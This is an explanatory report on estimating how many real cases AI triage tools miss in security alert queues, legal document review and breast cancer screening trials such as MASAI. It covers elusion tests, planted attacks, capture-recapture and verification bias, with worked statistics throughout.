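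The comparisons also need many test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 cases in each of the two conditions, which would take more than a year at one planted case a day. Planting cases much faster would make attacks seem more common. If Becker and colleagues' results apply to security work, it would also make analysts better at finding the kinds of attack that the test cases resemble. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate after the team stopped planting cases.

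## Estimating missed cases when the true number is unknown

Planting known attacks in the queue shows how often analysts recognise the attacks they see. But it doesn't account for the 40 attacks that tool A closed in the example month, because those never reached an analyst. Nobody has labelled the 98,000 closed alerts, so the team has to estimate how many attacks they contain before it can calculate recall.

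People's impressions are a poor basis for estimating how many cases were missed. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers tried to find 75% of the relevant documents in a collection. The searchers stopped when they believed they had reached 75%, but they had found 20%.

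A team can estimate how many attacks it missed by rereading some of the closed alerts, planting known attacks, comparing two detectors, or waiting to see which missed attacks are discovered later. These methods go wrong for different reasons, so the team can use them to check one another.

### Rereading a random sample

If a tool closes *N* alerts and analysts reread *n* of them at random and find *x* attacks, then

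missed attacks ≈ *N* × *x*/*n*.

Lawyers call this the elusion test. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side has requested. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read from the top until they find few relevant ones. They then read a random sample of the rest. The court in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* describes elusion as the share of documents classed as irrelevant that are in fact relevant, so it is the same measure as the false omission rate.

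Medical laboratories do something similar. US federal rules require a supervisor or another qualified person to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that a laboratory's screeners have read as negative.

The method works badly when misses are very rare. If analysts reread 1,000 of tool A's 98,000 closed alerts, which takes 167 hours, they will find no attacks about two-thirds of the time. The formula then gives zero missed attacks and a recall of 100%. If they find one attack, it gives 98 missed attacks and a recall of 38%. A sample of this size cannot produce an estimate near the true number of missed attacks, 40.

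A random sample of closed alerts that contains no attacks still sets an upper limit on the share of closed alerts that are attacks. If that share is *q*, the chance that *n* random alerts include no attacks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

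For tool A, the limit is 3/1,000 of 98,000 alerts, or 294 missed attacks. Recall is therefore somewhere between 17% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

Rereading 10%, as the smear laboratories do, would improve the estimate. Analysts would find four missed attacks on average. Finding four gives the correct estimate of 40, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 99, and recall anywhere from 38% to 83%. Rereading those 9,800 alerts would also take 1,633 hours, about five times as long as reading everything tool A escalates. Tool B misses only five attacks, so a 10% sample would contain none of them 59% of the time.

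*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the rule of three for ignoring what people already know, and recommends combining the sample with earlier evidence. Suppose a team thinks its tool is equally likely to miss 5 attacks a month or 40. The chance of finding no missed attacks in a sample of 1,000 is 95% in the first case and 66% in the second, so a clean sample raises the probability of the first case from 50% to 59%. This describes the evidence more fairly than an upper limit of 294 does, and shows how little the team has learned from 167 hours of reading.

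### Attacks that people dismissed

An elusion test samples only what the machine discarded. It assumes that people judged everything else correctly and that whoever rereads the sample recognises any missed cases in it.

O'Halloran and colleagues tested these assumptions during an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents on several topics, using two software tools. For one tool, the researchers compared the elusion test with a broader check, in which an independent reader judged samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents without seeing the earlier decisions.

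| Topic | Recall by elusion test | Recall by the broader check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 55% |

The elusion test's estimates were 16 to 36 points too high on five topics and 14 points too low on the sixth. They also changed when an independent reader judged the same samples, falling from 91% to 40% for topic 9 and rising from 67% to 93% for topic 7. The original readers knew that their sample came from documents the software had ranked low, so they may have expected to find nothing.

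Two of the study's researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, developed the rival tool, so the finding that it performed better deserves some caution. But the weakness of the elusion test doesn't depend on which tool is better.

Grossman had already designed a broader check as a court-appointed expert in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The order in that case requires an expert to read 500 documents that the review had accepted, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had discarded. The expert reads all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying the size of each group by the share that the expert finds relevant gives the number of relevant documents in it, and

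recall = relevant in the accepted group / relevant in all three groups.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted by people | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by people | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Discarded by software | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

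An elusion test would count all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant and add only the 80,000 relevant documents that were discarded, for a recall of 76%. Counting the relevant documents in all three groups gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme because it assumes that 40% of the documents people rejected were relevant.

A real case from June 2026 shows a similar gap, however. The law firm Redgrave tested a review of 45,004 documents in which software chose what a 24-person team would read. According to ACEDS, the elusion test found no relevant documents among those the software had left out, which implied 100% recall, but a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The team had rejected relevant documents that the software had correctly selected. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool achieved 88% recall on the same documents.

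ACEDS also reports that two US courts, one hearing lawsuits over Uber and the other over insulin prices, have rejected plans to rely on elusion tests alone and ordered samples from all three groups. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised the plaintiffs in both.

A security team has the same three groups: attacks that analysts confirmed, alerts they dismissed and alerts the AI closed. If analysts recognise 90% of the attacks tool A escalates, they confirm 54 and dismiss 6. Counting every attack among the closed alerts but missing those 6 would give a recall of 54/94, or 57%, when team recall is 54%. If analysts recognised only half, the same calculation would give 43% when team recall is 30%.

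But the court's sample sizes would be too small for a security team. In the ACEDS example, 2% of the discarded documents were relevant, so a sample of 2,000 contained 40 relevant ones. A sample of 2,000 of tool A's closed alerts would contain less than one attack on average.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the triage tool scores each alert, analysts can concentrate on the closed alerts most likely to be attacks. Suppose tools A and B are the same model at two thresholds. The 4,000 alerts that only tool B escalates then score just below tool A's threshold. They contain 35 of the 40 attacks tool A misses, and the other 94,000 closed alerts contain the remaining 5.

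Instead of rereading 1,000 alerts at random, analysts reread 800 of the 4,000 and 200 of the 94,000. On average they find seven attacks in the first group. Each alert they read there represents five, so the seven stand for 35 attacks. They will almost certainly find none in the second group, and the estimate is

4,000 × 7/800 + 94,000 × 0/200 = 35.

The number of cases missed just below the threshold is plausibly between 16 and 68. This range is much more useful than an upper limit of 294, and both take the same 167 hours of reading.

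In general, each attack found in the sample counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided items into groups and sampled high-risk items more often within each group. They tested this at Amazon on 342,035 items, 0.44% of which a model had misclassified. By checking 500 items this way, they estimated the error rate about as accurately as checking 3,200 at random would have. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a simpler method, checking 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups. Over 1,000 repetitions, this reduced the spread of its recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

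The gain depends on the scores being informative. In one of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's smaller tests, weighting by score without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people still label each sampled item.

The method measures near misses well but gives almost no information about attacks that the tool confidently closed. Its estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples, but a team draws only one. In the example, 99 samples in 100 contain none of the five attacks with very low scores, and the hundredth contains one, which adds 470 to the estimate. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in a sample of 200 alerts is compatible with as many as 1,410 attacks among the 94,000.

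Whether attacks scored far below the threshold are rare depends on the tool. The cybersecurity transformer that Mayoral-Vilches tested put most attack groups near the bottom of its ranking, and a team that sampled near its threshold would have missed them. A team can also group closed alerts by something other than the score. With an agent like those in ALERT-BENCH, it could sample more heavily from alerts closed after searches that found no records. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of those alerts came from the attack.

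### Planting known attacks

Airports can test how well security officers detect weapons without waiting for someone to bring a real one. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. The officer then learns that the threat was not real.

A security team can plant attacks in the same way, by running a harmless version of an attack or adding recorded events to its logs. The share the system catches is a direct estimate of recall, and the estimate's margin of error doesn't depend on how rare real attacks are. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for recall for each result.

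| Planted attacks | If the tool catches 60% | If the tool catches 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 89% to 98% |
| 300 | 54% to 65% | 92% to 97% |

Twenty cases are almost enough to tell tool A from tool B. A hundred give a narrower range for tool A than rereading 9,800 closed alerts did. The result also gives an estimate of the number missed:

missed attacks ≈ attacks caught × (1 − recall) / recall.

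With 60 attacks caught and a recall of 50% to 69%, tool A misses between 27 and 60.

Once the team has the cases, testing the AI alone on 300 alerts would take about an hour and cost $33 at AIDA's speed and price. Testing analysts takes longer because planting too many cases at once would change how often they expect to see an attack.

The part of the system that a case tests depends on where the team inserts it. An alert placed directly in an analyst's queue tests only the analyst, just as a threat image projected onto an airport X-ray screen tests the officer and not the machine. Events added to the logs test the detectors, the AI and the analysts together.

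The main danger is that planted attacks are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose half of all real attacks are of familiar kinds, of which the tool catches 90%, and half are unfamiliar, of which it catches 30%. Its overall recall is 60%. If the team plants only familiar attacks, it will measure 90%, and planting more of them will make it more confident in the wrong figure. In Canale's simulation, the gap in detection rates between familiar and unfamiliar attacks was even larger.

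The mix of attacks the team has seen is also biased, so copying it when planting attacks would not remove the bias. The tool catches three familiar attacks for every unfamiliar one, so the team would make 75% of its planted attacks familiar and measure a recall of 75%. It is safer to report recall separately for each kind of attack and to include kinds the team has only read about.

Airports have a similar problem. A projected knife is harder to spot at some angles, under other items or in a cluttered bag, so the image library has to be large and resemble what people really try to carry. The UK regulates the system for cabin bags, and the defence company QinetiQ describes in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* how it checks the quality and consistency of the images for the aviation regulator.

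Analysts may also recognise planted cases as tests, for example because the cases always use the same test account or arrive at the same hour. If analysts recognise a fifth of the planted cases and catch all of those, but catch 70% of the rest, the measured rate is 76%. Asking analysts afterwards which alerts they took for tests gives some idea of how often this happens. If they never mistake a real alert for a test, the planted cases are too easy to recognise.

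### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for attacks that two detectors find separately. If one finds *n*₁ attacks, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both lists, then the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

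*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

and the first detector's recall is *m*/*n*₂. Suppose tool A finds 60 attacks and a team of threat hunters, who search the logs without looking at the tool's verdicts, finds 50. If 30 are in both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100, and tool A's recall is 30/50 = 60%. Nobody has had to reread the closed alerts at random.

This calculation requires the two detectors to be independent, so that an attack one of them misses is no harder for the other to find. In practice, they often miss the same attacks. Suppose 30 of the 100 attacks leave no trace in the company's logs. Tool A still finds 60 and the hunters 50, but all of these come from the 70 visible attacks, so about 43 are now in both lists. The estimated total falls to 70, which omits the 30 invisible attacks, and tool A's recall appears to be 86%.

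Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment can test the formula because its designers knew that there were 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937, the human testers blocked 143, and both blocked 137. The formula uses only these last three numbers and estimates a total of 978 dangerous commands, which would put the classifier's recall at 96%. Its true recall was 89%. The formula also implies that only 35 commands got past both the classifier and the testers, but 110 did.

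The estimate can also be too high if the detectors specialise in different attacks. If tool A and the hunters had only 20 attacks in common, the estimated total would be 150. Poor record-keeping has the same effect, because an attack that appears under different names in the two lists is counted as two.

The best second detector therefore relies on different evidence. Reports from employees or customers are a good choice, while a second model that reads the same logs is a poor one. OpenAI, for example, has compared its agent monitor's flags with employees' reports. O'Halloran and colleagues also had two tools, but instead of assuming the tools were independent, they sampled 1,600 of the documents that neither had found. Such a sample directly shows whether both tools miss the same relevant documents, as long as those documents are common enough to appear in it.

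### Waiting for missed attacks to surface

Some missed attacks become known later, when an intruder demands a ransom, a bank reports fraud, or an investigation into one breach uncovers an earlier one. Similarly, breast screening programmes count cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

Suppose a tenth of tool A's 40 missed attacks are discovered within three months and a quarter within a year. The team would calculate a recall of 60/64, or 94%, after three months and 60/70, or 86%, after a year. If it knew that only a quarter of missed attacks are discovered within a year, it could multiply the ten it had found by four to get the correct number of misses. But to know that fraction, it would need to know how many attacks are never discovered, which is the number it is trying to estimate.

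The attacks that surface also differ from the rest. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want payment, while spies try to stay hidden. Later outcomes are therefore a better guide to attacks that did visible harm than to attacks in general. These outcomes can also be hard to trace back to an alert. A team that deletes its closed alerts after 90 days cannot tell whether the AI closed an alert about a breach discovered a year later.

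Even so, these cases are valuable evidence because they are real attacks that someone missed. Five breaches in a year, all traced to closed alerts, would be a good reason to doubt a measured recall of 99%.

### When only flagged items get checked

Investigators usually examine most closely what a tool has already flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It is common in studies of screening tests because doctors are reluctant to biopsy someone whose test was normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had this bias.

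Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to include the people who had no biopsy gives 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the recall is really 57%.

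The correction is the same calculation as weighted sampling, and it is just as sensitive to a single case when misses are few. The corrected recall would have been 77% if biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 people with normal scans, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction, because none of the women who tested negative and had the full examination had the disease. If one of them had, the figure would have been 70%.

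The correction also assumes that the decision to check someone depended only on the test result. Security teams rarely meet this condition, because analysts reopen closed alerts when something else makes them suspicious. Suppose they reopen 100 of tool A's closed alerts for this reason and find three attacks. Counting only checked alerts gives a recall of 60/63, or 95%. Scaling up three in 100 to all 98,000 closed alerts gives 2,940 missed attacks and a recall of 2%. The true recall is 60%, but the team cannot estimate it from these 100 alerts because the analysts did not choose them at random.

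Some studies check everyone, but less thoroughly when the test is negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Of these, 57 had a blood-vessel X-ray, which could confirm a clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. A clot that dissolved without causing symptoms would have counted as a correct negative result, making the scan look more accurate than it was. A team can overestimate its monitoring tool in the same way if it investigates escalated alerts for an hour but closed ones for only a minute.

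### Combining the methods on a small budget

A team using tool A could get a reasonable estimate of missed cases from about 50 hours of extra reading a month, equal to 15% of the time it spends on escalated alerts. The court's three-group sample is a good starting point, and the team could add planted attacks because real ones are rare.

| Monthly task | Number | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
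| Reread closed alerts from just below the threshold | 200 | Near misses by the AI |
| Reread other closed alerts | 50 | Attacks the AI confidently closed |
| Reread alerts that analysts dismissed | 50 | Analysts' mistakes |
| Plant attacks in the logs | 20 | Team recall, and where attacks are lost |

Someone who did not handle the alerts should reread them without seeing the earlier verdicts. Mixing in known attacks stops this reader from assuming that every alert is harmless, and shows what share of them the reader recognises. If the reader recognises 80% of the known attacks, the team should divide the number of missed attacks the reader finds by 0.8.

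One month would produce too few results to use. Over a year, the reader would find about 21 attacks among the 2,400 alerts from just below the threshold. Each represents 20 missed attacks, which gives an estimate of 35 missed a month, with a plausible range of 22 to 54. If the team's recall is 54%, the 240 planted attacks would measure it to within about six points. About 12 planted attacks a month would reach analysts, raising the share of attacks in their queue from 3.0% to 3.6%, which would barely affect their expectations. If the vendor changes the model during the year, the team has to restart the count, but it can run its stored attacks through the new model the same day.

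The 600 other closed alerts would still be too few to set a useful upper limit on confident misses. Planted attacks are a better test for these because the team can see what score the tool gave each one it closed. If many scored far below the threshold, real attacks may have scored that low too, and the team should shift some of its rereading to lower-scoring alerts.

Comparing the two methods' results can expose an error that neither would reveal alone. Analysts confirm 54 attacks a month. If they and the AI caught 95% of planted attacks, that rate would imply about three missed attacks a month, but the estimate from rereading is at least 22 just below the threshold. In that case, the planted attacks would almost certainly be too easy to catch.

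When the reader finds a missed attack, the team should search for similar closed alerts but exclude anything it finds this way from the estimate, because those alerts were not part of the random sample. The team should also consider what kind of attack was missed. Under the order in the chicken case, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate document review, but the number alone does not settle the question, because it also matters whether the missed documents contain anything new. Ten missed scans of the same web server may matter less than one missed theft of an administrator's password. If the team adds a version of each missed attack to the planted cases, including attacks discovered through later breaches, the planted cases gradually become more like the attacks the tool misses.

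## How breast screening trials count missed cancers

Waiting for missed cases to be discovered works better in breast screening than in computer security, because doctors eventually diagnose most missed cancers, some of them before the next screen, as interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the rate of interval cancers a key quality indicator for screening programmes. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and more women die of them.

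The number of cancers found at screening is more informative than reading time, but a clinic can raise it by finding tiny cancers that would never have caused harm, while still missing dangerous ones. Finding these harmless cancers does not lower the interval cancer rate, because they would not have led to a diagnosis between screens.

A clinic's interval cancer rate includes both cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that nobody could have seen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 8 (17%), that 19 (41%) had not been visible, and that the other 19 had left only slight signs. In a randomised trial, fast-growing or invisible cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so if the groups' interval cancer rates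 differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is how radiologists read the images.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial in which AI support cut reading workload by 44% is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). From April 2021 to December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, after clinic staff had taken their images. The women and those staff did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did.

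In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for examinations scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. The AI could not close a case without a radiologist reading the examination.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard double reading group, or about 1.2 and 2.1 per woman. They found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

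At this stage, the safety requirement was only that the AI group's detection rate exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading found 5.1 per 1,000, so AI-supported reading could have found 40% fewer and still met the requirement. The 2023 report showed that AI support reduced workload and was unlikely to have caused a large drop in detection, but it could not show how many cancers each group had missed.

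*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists the underlying counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
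| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Team recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Team recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total known after two years. The gain in team recall was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups.

These recall figures depend on the length of follow-up. In the Los Angeles study of Transpara, which counted cancers diagnosed within a year, radiologists had a recall of 88.6%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months, slightly longer than the three years between their screens, and the first reader's recall was 43.7%. The readers and the women also differed between these studies, so longer follow-up explains only part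 of the gap. But a vendor should not compare its recall after one year with a rival's recall after three years.

### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This test makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving work. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

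The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Showing that a 12% reduction was real would take well over half a million women in each group. Even so, ecancer's report begins by stating that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%.

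The AI passed narrowly. By the usual approximation for such ratios, which reproduces the published interval, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. If the two methods were equally good and about 93 interval cancers were expected in each group, the AI would pass this test only about one time in four, so failing it would have been weak evidence that the AI was worse.

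For every 100,000 women, the margin allows up to 35 more interval cancers, while the AI saves about 92,000 readings. At that limit, each extra interval cancer would come with about 2,600 fewer readings, or 22 hours of work at half a minute each. A hospital that finds this trade-off unacceptable would need a smaller margin and a larger trial.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 vs 89), large (38 vs 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 vs 59). This is encouraging because screening most needs to catch these cancers early. But Gommers and colleagues present the counts as descriptive, and even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, could easily be due to chance.

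### What the extra cancers were

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should develop nearly the same number of cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65.

Some of the extra cancers were probably present in the double-reading group too, but had not yet caused symptoms. If so, double reading missed them, and its true recall is lower than 73.8%. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would reduce the AI group's recall from 80.5% to 76.9%, only 3 points above double reading.

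The types of cancer give some evidence about which explanation is right. In the 2023 report, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. In the later results for all the women, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but small invasive cancers can also be harmless. The next screening round should help settle the matter, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI found them early, but its count would be unchanged if the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

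Neither outcome would directly show that women live longer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that no study has yet shown that AI-supported screening affects survival.

### Whether the result carries over

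MASAI tested one AI product on one manufacturer's X-ray machines in one country, over one screening round, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Other products may do worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI working alone and found an average AUC of 0.89. It estimated that the AUC in a new setting could be from 0.73 to 0.96, and recommended that each programme test the AI on its own images before using it.

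*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A vendor that tested only on cancers found at screening would report a clear improvement, although the new version was no better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had missed.

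In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), American radiologists Wendie Berg and Amy Patel object that US clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram. MASAI saved work by removing the second reader from most examinations. A US clinic that copied it would add readings, because two radiologists would read the highest-scoring examinations. The clinic might still find more cancers, but MASAI did not compare AI support with a single reader.

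The trial also changed two things at once. The scores determined how many people read each examination, which saved work. The marks showed readers where to look, which may be the main reason they found more cancers. A hospital that adopted the triage without the marks might not find more cancers.

### Computer-aided detection

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms is much older than Transpara. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, fewer than 5% of clinics adopted it at first, and use grew quickly after Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of US mammograms.

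In early studies that used many images with cancer, computer-aided detection (CAD) systems working alone found a larger share of the cancers than radiologists did, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Later, large studies of ordinary screening found no significant improvement in accuracy with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one, by Fenton and colleagues, in which radiologists became less accurate overall with CAD. Another, published in 2011, found more call-backs but no increase in the share of cancers detected, and no sign that radiologists were finding cancers at an earlier stage.

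False marks are a likely cause. CAD systems put one or two on an average examination. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist sees 200 to 400 false marks for each woman with the disease. Radiologists then have little reason to look twice at a mark, even if the system marks nearly every cancer.

CAD spread despite these disappointing results. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had it by 2016, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Modern AI is far more accurate, so CAD's failure doesn't mean AI will fail too. But CAD had also done well in tests on collections of mammograms with a high proportion of cancers, so a trial in ordinary screening is worth its cost.

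### When nobody reads the scan

The AI in MASAI could at most remove the second reader. A tool that rules out examinations before anyone reads them saves more work, but any cancer in those examinations goes undetected until the woman's next screen or first symptoms. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to choose the threshold for such a tool.

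Researchers used 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, all of which radiologists had already read. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 864 cases. An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the mammograms that scored below a threshold.

Suppose the AI rules out *n* mammograms. Let *g* be the number of cancers among them, and *c* the number of those that radiologists had caught. Let *m* be the number of cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining mammograms, and *s* the share of these that they would now catch. The framework then has four measures:

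- caseload reduction = *n* / all mammograms
- gross false omission rate = *g*/*n*
- net false omission rate = *c*/*n*
- adjusted net false omission rate = (*c* − *sm*)/*n*

The gross rate counts every cancer the AI rules out. The net rate excludes cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway, because the AI did not make those women worse off. The adjustment counts in the AI's favor any additional cancers that radiologists might catch when they have fewer mammograms to read and a larger share of them show cancer.

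Bernstein and colleagues compared two thresholds, assuming for illustration that *s* is 30%. The last two rows below show team recall calculated from their counts. Team recall was 83% when radiologists read everything.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mammograms ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers ruled out | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers ruled out that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
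| Cancers radiologists had missed in the rest | 129 | 66 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted net false omission rate | −0.02% | 0.14% |
| Team recall if reading does not improve | 79% | 67% |
| Team recall if *s* is 30% | 84% | 69% |

The false omission rates look tiny at both thresholds, for the same reason that tools A and B had excellent negative predictive values. At the higher threshold, a net rate of 0.17% corresponds to a 16-point fall in team recall.

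The higher threshold comes from Youden's J, a common rule that maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. This threshold is optimal only for someone who gives the two rates equal weight, though Bernstein and colleagues call it "mathematically optimal". Because there are 131 cancer-free mammograms for every one with cancer, equal weight means that missing a cancer counts the same as reading 131 cancer-free mammograms. Few patients would accept a missed cancer to save a radiologist about an hour, the time it takes to read those mammograms at half a minute each. At the limit of MASAI's margin, the equivalent figure is 22 hours.

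The lower threshold is where the adjusted rate is roughly zero, meaning that newly caught cancers make up for the ones the AI rules out. This depends on *s*, which nobody has measured. To break even at 0.05, radiologists would have to catch 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed, or 23%. If they caught only 10%, the clinic would miss 17 more cancers than before. At 0.20, even catching all 66 missed cancers would not make up for the 141 the AI ruled out. No improvement in reading could make up for the losses once this AI ruled out more than about 60% of mammograms.

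An *s* of 30% seems optimistic for rule-out alone. Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed fewer cancers when the share of mammograms with cancer rose from about 1% to 50%, but the lower threshold raises that share only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Marks on the remaining images could help more. But if radiologists become more inclined to suspect cancer because the AI kept a mammogram, they may also call back more healthy women.

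Rule-out would also have spared some women without cancer a call-back: 2,444 at the lower threshold and 5,803 at the higher one. Bernstein and colleagues offer all these numbers as examples, not recommendations. They suggest that a regulator could require an adjusted rate of zero, after a study had measured *s* by having radiologists read the same images with and without the AI.

### A Spanish trial of unread scans

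Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*) tested rule-out in ordinary screening in Córdoba, Spain. They put each of 31,301 women's examinations through two processes. In one, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other, Transpara 1.7 classed examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

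The AI process left 19,917 examinations unread and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It still found more cancers, 228 compared with 198. The call-back rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which failed the trial's non-inferiority test. There were about seven extra call-backs for each extra cancer found, a trade-off many programmes might accept.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* breaks down the 252 cancers found by the AI process, standard reading, or both. The AI process alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the AI had ruled out 11, and radiologists using the AI had read the other 13 but missed them. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although fewer than half of the women screened had it.

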